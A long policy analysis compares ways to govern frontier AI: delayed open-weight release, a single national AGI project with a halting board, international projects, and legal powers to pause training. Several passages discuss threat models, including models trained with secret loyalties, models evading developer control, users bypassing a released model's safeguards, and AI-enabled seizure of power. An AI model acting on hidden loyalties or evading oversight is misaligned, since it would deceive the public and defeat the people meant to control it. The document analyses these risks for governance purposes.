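Open release suits coexistence because a government that can download a capable model has less to fear from falling behind, and needs no foreign company's permission to use it. The government may still become dependent on foreign developers. CFG warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Lawfare compares these models with the subsidised Chinese telecoms equipment that Ethiopia later struggled to do without. The comparison is only partly fair, since a downloaded model keeps working if relations worsen, but the country would still need someone to supply the next one. Open release could also undermine Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's aim of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, who can download a public model as easily as a government can.

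Buterin's followers value open release because it stops a few companies from deciding who may use AI. It also reaches defenders whom no early-access programme has approved, but people disagree about whether it helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei rejects the July letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. The balance probably differs between fields, so the defensive acceleration case for release is strongest where defenders can act fast, which is easier in software than in biology.

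During a pause, monitoring chips wouldn't reliably reveal who was still using published models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster that size has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run such a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within about a year.

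People can also improve a model after its weights are published. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after initial training. The two share a base model, but GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. During a pause, people could keep improving downloaded models this way unless the treaty restricted that too, so every release before a pause makes the pause harder to enforce.

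A company that publishes the weights of its best model gives away its lead. NTIA, a US government agency, warned some years ago that rivals could build on American weights and so undercut controls on chips. But Amazon gave away little by releasing Ergo, because Chinese developers could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede open models to China. Sullivan and Feldman likewise mention promoting open models as a way to shape what other countries adopt. Someone who favours an American lead can consistently support publishing the second-best models and guarding the best.

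### Which models, and after what delay

The camps disagree more about openness in general than about particular models. The table gives a rough judgement of what most supporters of each vision have reason to want.

| Model | Pause | Defence | Lead | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous skills found | Release, with some unease | Release | Release | Release |
| Strong cyber skills, six months after defenders got an equivalent | Withhold | Release | Release if rivals have an equivalent | Release |
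| Strong cyber skills, level with the best closed model | Withhold | Wait | Withhold | Divided |
| Could help an amateur start a pandemic | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Most open-weight models belong in the top row, and nobody has a good reason to want those in the bottom row released. The serious dispute is over models with strong cyber skills. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. Anthropic's position is compatible with that. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

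A waiting period could begin when defenders get a comparable model. Suppose regulators set it at six months, a little longer than the four and a half months that might pass between finding a flaw and installing the fix. Going by Raschka's general index, Amazon would have had to delay Ergo by about a week, and Moonshot would have had to delay Kimi K3.1 Pro by about four months. The developer catching up fastest would face the longest delay. At present that is a Chinese company, so the Chinese government might well see the rule as protection for American business. Regulators could reduce that suspicion by limiting the rule to models with demonstrated dangerous skills and applying it equally to American developers.

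One company's delay also achieves little by itself. If the company waits six months and a competitor posts an equally capable model after two, defenders have only two months.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A staged release gives a developer a last chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. But two weeks is about a tenth of the time a repair might take. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, without saying what test result would have stopped the release.

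A stronger version would let an outside tester extend the delay. The tester would need to allow for later improvements, since Z.ai took only two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. If a model is just below the danger threshold when it is released, anyone with enough computing power could train it past that threshold within months.

Amodei argues that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. China's proposed licences could include such a test, and the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. They could begin with biological weapons, where their interests are closest.

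### Making open models harder to misuse

Developers would have less need to choose between releasing and withholding if they could publish a model that stayed safe when other people modified it. CFG rates research on this as very urgent and as useful in all five of its scenarios, though less so if a few firms dominate and already restrict open weights. It names three approaches:

- Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data.
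- Machine unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training.
- Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive attempts to strip them out.

All three are "in their infancy", and CFG accepts that fully preventing misuse may be impossible. Amodei also mentions modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the research company AE Studio. It aims to confine some knowledge to a separate part of the model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the public version.

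These methods look more promising for biology than for software. A model can be useful to most people without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a developer who removed everything useful to a hacker might also ruin the model for programmers. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

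The research helps under all four visions, though unequally. It gives supporters of defence and coexistence a way to spread AI with less danger. A pause would work better if the last models published before it were harder to misuse, but the research doesn't affect copies already in circulation. Supporters of a lead gain some protection against terrorists, but a model that refuses to help create a virus can still help a rival's engineers write code.

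The main danger is that a developer will publish a model's weights because it trusts an unproven safeguard. Independent testers could reduce this danger by trying to restore the missing ability before release and reporting how much they spent. If they succeeded for $500, the safeguard would offer little protection. If restoring the ability cost as much as building it into another open model, publishing this one would add little risk.

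## A single national AI project

In a single national project, a government gathers its country's frontier AI development into one organisation, whereas open release spreads frontier AI as widely as possible. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would eventually do this. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work.

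The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of US GDP in their peak years, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for MIRI. Half a percent of today's GDP would be roughly $150 billion a year, less than twice what Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Private investors already fund AI on this scale, so a national project would mainly change who controls it.

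### How many developers each version leaves

The table starts from the three American companies with the strongest public models.

| Form | What the government does | Leading American developers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security contracts | Helps each company guard its weights | Three |
| Minority stakes | Owns a small share of each company | Three, with a shareholder in common |
| National champion | Gives one company contracts and computing power | One ahead, two behind |
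| Shared base model | Trains the largest models and lets companies adapt and sell them | One trainer, many sellers |
| Merger | Puts the companies' staff and computers under one management | One |
| State ownership | Takes over the companies | Three or one, depending on whether it merges them |

Ownership and centralisation are separate choices. A government could own three competing laboratories, or create a monopoly without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control who gets essential supplies. A president who reserved enough computing power for one project would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. The Act's wording seems to allow this, but lawyers might well contest it, especially if Congress hadn't approved.

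Some people support public ownership of AI companies for reasons other than winning a race. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take a dangerous technology away from oligarchs, which is a reason for the state to own the companies but not to merge them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both public ownership and a merger, and points out that every big technological revolution has produced calls for political control.

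### What Washington has done so far

In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). These stakes wouldn't create a national project, because a 5% shareholder gets a share of the profits but can't stop a training run.

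In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and with other groups, including infrastructure operators and religious organisations. It builds on September's voluntary safety pact, a one-page document without penalties or a timeline, which Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. One of the four officials, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

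The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on risks and discussed no new laws (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It may also let the companies set up their own body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). These steps coordinate separate companies but don't move them towards a merger.

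### What one project could do better

American companies lead China by about eight months, but competition among them discourages them from using that lead for safety. A single project would remove this competition. It could also apply one set of conditions for stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with Anthropic's policy at the time, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

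Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the gain would probably be smaller. Teams inside one project may still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems. Some of the best analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from employees of OpenAI's rivals, who would have been working in the same organization as OpenAI's staff if the companies had merged.

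The effect on security is also uncertain. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights to thieves each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 27%, and a single project with equally good defences would reduce that to 10%. But the project would hold the best work of all three, so thieves would try harder to steal it. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to stop terrorists and minor states than to stop China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have a stronger motive to try. The government could also help several companies defend themselves without merging them.

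Pooling computers would speed up research. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as the earlier comparison of American and Chinese labs implied, three equal companies that combined their chips would move about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. Bureaucracy and the months lost to reorganising thousands of staff would reduce this gain.

### How rivals might respond

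China could merge its own laboratories. If both countries sped up 1.7 times, the gap in ability would stay the same, but China would need less than five months to close it instead of eight. The American project would then have less time to stop and check its work before China caught up than the separate companies had.

China might also try to slow the United States down. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan and its chip factories. Barnett and Scher think that a project resembling the Manhattan Project could provoke sabotage or a threat of nuclear war. They list seven ways it could fail:

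- The United States loses its lead.
- Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- A war breaks out.
- Hardware or software limits stop progress.
- The project builds a misaligned system.
- Its AI doesn't give it a decisive advantage.
- Somebody abuses the power it creates, or politics prevents anyone from using it.

Even if each failure had only a 10% chance, and they were independent, the project would avoid all seven less than half the time.

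Barnett and Scher expect a national project to carry a lower risk of misuse than today's light regulation (low instead of high), but higher risks of war and of a lasting tyranny (high instead of medium). They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These are the judgements of researchers who want a halt. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would rate the risk of losing control lower, but would still have to weigh the increased risks of war and tyranny.

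### Who would control it

People who seize a country by force have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and some of those soldiers and officials can refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do their work would need far fewer willing helpers. The danger of a takeover grows if that leader also has the only copy of the best system.

A single project would make it easier for one person or faction to seize power, according to Forethought. No competitor would have a similar model, and the project would have no commercial reason to share its best one. It would work closely with the president, so the country would have fewer independent centres of power. Someone could also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it favoured one person or faction while appearing to serve the public. Fewer outside experts would be able and motivated to find that loyalty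 than if several companies were developing AI.

Congress could require the project to sell access or limit its ties to the government, but a project with enough power might ignore those rules. Competition between developers is a check on power that is harder to remove. Forethought's best guess is therefore that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of stopping development in time, provided the project really would stop.

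Secrecy would make abuses harder to expose. Testers like METR would need the government's permission to inspect the project, and an engineer who went to the press could face prosecution. Existing law protects federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. A better standard would protect anyone who reasonably believes that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

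### A project that can turn back

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is a good idea. The most important recommendation is that the project's leaders keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they can't build AGI safely.

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. The project's technical staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority, at four kinds of checkpoint:

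- before a large training run begins
- after the main stage of training
- before staff start using the model
- before the model gets more access to computers or data

If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, any two members could block the next step. A divided board would therefore stop the project, while a divided company under pressure from competitors will probably carry on.

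Waiting for a board could take too long in an emergency. Junior engineers would therefore be able to halt a training run immediately, much as a worker at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would have the final say. Urgent warnings could go through something like CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

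Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can yet make a watertight safety case for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Requiring such a safety case would be demanding for a project created to beat China. A conscientious board might have to pause the project for years while China continued, and the president would be under great pressure to replace the board.

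The board might be easy to replace. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing members as the United States does for its nuclear safety bodies, where the president chooses them and the Senate confirms them. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president may be able to dismiss members who vote to stop. The proposal also doesn't cover concentration of power, and it limits the board to technical safety as far as possible. Congress could at least ask the board to check AI systems for secret loyalties, a technical question with political consequences.

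A separate team, perhaps at the Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories, would develop ways to verify a treaty. It wouldn't need the project's secrets, so it could work with foreign researchers. The government could fund this team now, whether or not it ever wants a national project.

### Where the visions divide

Some people want a careful developer to hold a lead in AI. A national project could give them more time than any one company has, years instead of months by Greenblatt's estimate, but it might replace the company they were counting on. The government would choose the project's managers, perhaps for speed, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far officials and a developer can disagree about acceptable uses of AI. Supporters who trust a particular company have reason to prefer security contracts, which protect it without replacing its management.

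A pause would be easier to arrange with one developer than with three. Barnett and Scher accept this, and add that a national project that decided its own strategy was too dangerous could switch to building technology to enforce a halt. They still oppose starting a national project because it would rush towards the systems they most fear. If the law made winning the project's goal, its leaders would have a reason to explain away bad test results. A law with the safety features above might make the project useful for a pause, but only if the board could stay in place after its first unpopular decision.

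Most versions would hinder defensive acceleration, because a monopoly has little reason to sell its best models cheaply, so hospitals and small security firms would probably get worse tools. The shared base model would do less damage, since companies would compete to adapt it and sell access. Forethought also suggests keeping several developers in business by requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and if both keep improving at the rates given earlier, it grows tenfold in ten or eleven months. Competitors could therefore stay within about a year of the leader. However, every sale would create another copy of the weights that thieves could steal.

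A single national project conflicts most directly with multipolar coexistence, because it would seek the kind of dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. Rivals might find one large project easier to watch than three companies, but the government would have strong reasons to hide it and isolate its computers, which would undermine MAIM.

### Sharing control with other countries

Some people would prefer an international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory that European states run together. The name covers quite different plans. CFG recommends a jointly governed European laboratory, which would add another developer to the existing ones. Barnett and Scher describe a closely monitored laboratory that would work slowly as an exception to a global halt. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, tentatively supports developing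 AGI this way and drafts a treaty for such a project.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become something like a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary agreement. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. Non-member countries would get major benefits and credible assurances that the project wouldn't violate their sovereignty.

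Sharing control among allies would make a coup harder, since one president couldn't legally direct the project alone. But the partners' votes would offer little protection if all the computers were in one country and its government sent in troops. The partners would need to hold some of the hardware, or keys needed to run it. Shared control would also do little to reassure China, which would face a richer rival with more members. Assurances about sovereignty would be more credible if Chinese inspectors could visit the data centres.

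A project that included China could end the race between the two governments, but each would still need to know that the other wasn't using what its scientists learned there in a secret project at home. That requires much the same inspections as a pause. The inspections would have to come first, because without them both sides could use the joint laboratory's work to race faster. If the two governments could agree on inspections, a joint laboratory would be a reasonable way to resume work after a halt, and supporters of coexistence could accept it too. Buterin's followers would still object to a monopoly, even an international one, unless it only trained and tested models and left others to adapt and sell them.

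## A legal power to delay or halt training

A government could leave AI with private companies and take the legal power to delay or halt training at any of them, whereas a board that could stop a national project would control only one developer. Amodei outlined an American law of this kind in November 2026. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree to a slowdown, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs worldwide.

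| | Amodei's outline | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A US agency, following set procedures | The American and Chinese governments | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| On what evidence | Risk assessments, outside tests, reports from evaluators inside the companies | Joint audits of chips and data centres, then progress on alignment | The number of operations in a training run, with no need to show danger |
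| For how long | 60–90 days per much stronger model, or until safeguards catch up | About ten years | As long as alignment takes, possibly decades |
| How it ends | The wait runs out, or the developer fixes the problem | Expert-level AI works on alignment under guard, then superintelligence arrives around 2040 | Members conclude that superintelligence can be built safely |

### Amodei's outline and Anthropic's narrower bill

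Amodei considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks companies must slow down. Under the proposed five-part law, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

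The fourth part is a waiting period. A company that had trained a much stronger model couldn't use it to help build later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor faster than people can check the results. It wouldn't restrict other uses, so the company could sell the model in the meantime if it passed its tests.

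The fifth part controls the pace directly. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two methods that Amodei would accept. The government could limit the compute that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and release of stronger models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. He suggests that Congress let CAISI decide when a pause is warranted. CAISI has a small budget and rapid turnover of directors, so Congress would have to rebuild it first.

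Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers limits on research compute to a power to block models. To block a model, officials must judge how dangerous it is, and the science of risk assessment can't yet settle disputes about that. Lifland still thinks the government should have this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A compute limit doesn't require officials to judge a model's danger, but it has to be severe. By the square-root rule used earlier, halving the pace of research requires cutting compute by three-quarters.

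Anthropic had proposed a much weaker power to Congress a month earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's confidential draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

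That test might stop the release of a finished model, but it would rarely stop training, because a model that doesn't exist yet can hardly pose an imminent risk. Amodei's November outline goes further by covering "unacceptable" risk and training, but it leaves the agency to decide what counts as unacceptable.

### Two agreements between rivals

Plan A needs the United States and China to act together, with joint audits and the power to disable each other's new computers. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, before any deal, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. So although the plan's aim is international, it first needs a domestic power to halt research.

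The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would set fixed limits, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover models well below today's frontier, since DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. At the speeds used earlier, a cluster of 30,000 chips would reach the banned level in about 23 hours. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored would take 18 days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the banned level.

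The limits are low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time, so Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research and letting the Executive Council change the limits. They want few parties to have a say in these changes so that the council can act quickly. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI for permitted uses, and those that stay out could face sanctions.

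The treaty is least definite about when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues say that it should last until developers can build superintelligence safely, and they describe their treaty as one form of a prohibition that tens of thousands of people called for in late 2025. That public statement set two conditions for lifting the prohibition, "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support, but gave no test for either. A council could argue for years about whether agreement among nine in ten experts is a consensus, or whether the dissenters have found a fatal flaw.

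The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it probably will be. Under Amodei's law, an agency has to show that a model is too risky, so the developer can proceed if there is doubt. Under the treaty, training stays halted until whoever wants to resume shows that it is safe. People who think misalignment would probably kill everyone want the treaty's rule. Those who put the risk at a few per cent, and expect AI to cure diseases, will think a halt lasting decades sacrifices a great deal.

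### What companies and officials did in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, AI company employees asked for the means to slow automated AI research. This is a more modest request than a halt, and one that people with quite different views can sign.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The government responded that month with the voluntary safety pact. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the pact covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

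On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay is meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and no incident prompted it. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

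David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion has some basis, since evaluators, lawyers and risk reports take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's, and Anthropic drafted both the outline and the October bill. But a company seeking protection usually asks Congress to override state laws and limit its liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei asking for neither. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and obeying it wouldn't shield a company from lawsuits.

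*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would also exempt any developer that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research. The waiting period would first bind the company with the strongest model, which at present is arguably Anthropic. The charge of protecting the leading companies fits the October draft better, because that draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reports. It might override the Illinois law that Mintz (2026) describes as the first to require yearly independent audits of frontier models. Whether the charge holds would depend on which version Congress passed.

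### Why a delay by one company buys so little

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even allowing for that, the postponement is less than a tenth of the delay. Anthropic has postponed one training run but not its research, so staff can keep testing ideas, improving existing models and preparing a better run for January.

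Competition would limit how much time a longer delay could gain. Suppose Anthropic would develop a dangerous ability in 12 months, an American rival in 14 and a Chinese company in 20. If Anthropic alone stopped work for a year, the rival would develop the ability first, only two months later than Anthropic would have. If every American company stopped for a year, the Chinese company would be first, and the delay would be eight months. Only a halt that also covered the Chinese company would gain the full year. The eight-month estimate may be too low, since Chinese developers learn from American ones and would slow down somewhat if American work stopped.

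The delay can still be worthwhile because Anthropic's own model should be better guarded and better aligned. Johnson reports that Amodei also hopes to nudge other companies towards a larger halt. A public example may do that, but if a company loses customers while it waits, its competitors may decide not to delay.

Waiting periods do better because they apply again with each new model. Lifland estimates that the 60–90 day wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which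 is only slightly worse than the newest one. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation. Both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

The effect could be smaller still, because Amodei's wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If regulators set the threshold at a 10% higher score, a company could make ten successive improvements of 8% and more than double its score without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of its immediate predecessor.

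### A dormant power as an option

A power to halt training may sit unused for years. Like an option in finance, it has a cost even if nobody exercises it, and its value depends on what might happen. It is worth having when

chance of need × benefit > upkeep + chance of misuse × harm.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the country will need to halt a training run, and that halting it would bring a benefit of 100. The expected benefit is 10. If upkeep costs 1 and misuse would do harm of 100, the power is worth having only if the chance of misuse is below 9%.

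The numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a halt will be necessary should accept up to a 49% chance of misuse, while someone who puts that chance at 2% should accept no more than a 1% chance of misuse. Supporters of a pause and people who fear concentrated power can therefore agree about how trustworthy a government is and still disagree about giving it this power.

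The calculation also assumes that officials would use the power in time, but safeguards against misuse can delay them. Suppose that without court approval a halt would work in nine emergencies out of ten, with a 12% chance of misuse. The net value would be 9 − 1 − 12, or −4. If requiring court approval meant that the halt worked in only seven emergencies out of ten, but cut the chance of misuse to 4%, the net value would be 7 − 1 − 4, or +2, so the slower power would be better.

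Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act at once in an imminent emergency, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would avoid much of the trade-off, because a wrongful halt would delay a company by weeks, provided officials couldn't reissue the same order.

### The evidence on misuse

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

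In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

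Neither designation halted training, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that officials will use security powers against a domestic company in a contract dispute, and that courts may disagree about whether this is legal. The appeals ruling came 200 days after Anthropic first sued. A halt of that length would use up most of an eight-month lead, even if the company eventually won in court.

A second case came closer to a halt. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Days after Fable 5's release, officials had learned that users could bypass its safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon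 Valley* (2026). Sacks said officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model.

That may have been a reasonable response to a real danger. But the department used export control laws in a way that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented, and officials settled the matter with the company in hurried phone calls. The episode shows that a government with no proper power to stop a model may improvise one.

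Existing powers could already be misused, even without a new law. If they carry a 12% chance of misuse, a law that replaced them with a power carrying an 8% chance would reduce the danger, while a law that only added another power would increase it. Anthropic's October draft deals with this by forbidding any other department, agency or officer to suspend a model. The company has an obvious interest in that clause, but people who fear misuse also have good reason to want it.

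Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because of the risk of such abuse. They accept that the executive would need to act quickly and decisively against a runaway AI or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, which is why earlier writers on AI governance concentrated on emergency powers. But a president could use the same speed and discretion to punish opponents or stay in office. As a partial safeguard, they suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

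Their objection applies most strongly to broad discretion, as under the Defense Production Act. A halt with a published trigger, a court's approval and an expiry date is close to the conditional rules they support. Anthropic's framework adds a requirement that all models of equivalent capability meet the same standard. This could be the most useful safeguard against political abuse, because a president who wanted to punish one company would also have to stop comparable models made by political allies.

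### What one state's power does under each vision

Supporters of a lead have much to gain from a power that the United States holds alone. A careful company that slows down now loses ground to American competitors, while a waiting period for all of them would leave their order unchanged. But by Lifland's figures, the wait would delay the most capable systems by three and a half to five months, which could use up more than half of a six-to-nine-month lead over China if Chinese companies continued at full speed. Supporters also have to accept that officials might stop the company they trust most.

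A pause also needs domestic law, because a government can't credibly promise another government that it will stop its own companies unless it has the power to do so. But Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months. Supporters of a pause also have to worry that politicians will pass a 60-day wait and consider the problem solved.

The waiting period does little for defensive acceleration, since a company could sell its model during the wait. Blocking a release would help more, because it would give hospitals and software maintainers time to make repairs. Buterin's followers would still distrust an agency that could choose whom to stop. A law limited to commercial developers would also leave out the military, which Buterin fears most. He could accept a large cut in everyone's compute as a fallback, but that needs international control.

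Under multipolar coexistence, a visible American slowdown would ease China's fear of falling too far behind to catch up. But China couldn't rely on it, because Washington could lift the halt overnight, or stop private companies while a government laboratory kept training models in secret. China might even suspect that the halt was meant to hide such a laboratory.

### What changes when rivals are bound together

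An agreement that binds both governments addresses that fear, provided that inspectors can confirm what each side's chips are doing. It would suit coexistence well, because neither power could pull far ahead or would need to sabotage the other. It would suit countries outside the Executive Council less well, because they would have to live with limits set by the United States and China.

Supporters of a pause need such an agreement, but they would still have to choose between Plan A's supervised progress and MIRI's halt. Someone who wants lasting American dominance would see either agreement as seriously harmful. Amodei takes a middle position, seeking to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, though China may doubt that a country denying it chips wants an equal bargain.

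Under joint control, neither government could exempt itself without the other knowing, which is an advantage for people who fear concentrated power. But the two governments acting together could still dominate everyone else. MIRI's limits would also apply to the small, independent developers that defensive acceleration depends on.

Congress could write a domestic law that leads towards a shared one with China. Short delays would apply whatever China did. A longer halt would begin only when China accepted equivalent limits that inspectors could check, and would lapse if either country expelled the inspectors. This would give supporters of a pause a legal mechanism before negotiations began, and assure those who want the United States to keep its lead that a long halt couldn't bind it alone. The two governments could build on their agreement to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The conditional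 halt would fail if, as Lifland worries, China will negotiate only after the United States has stopped.
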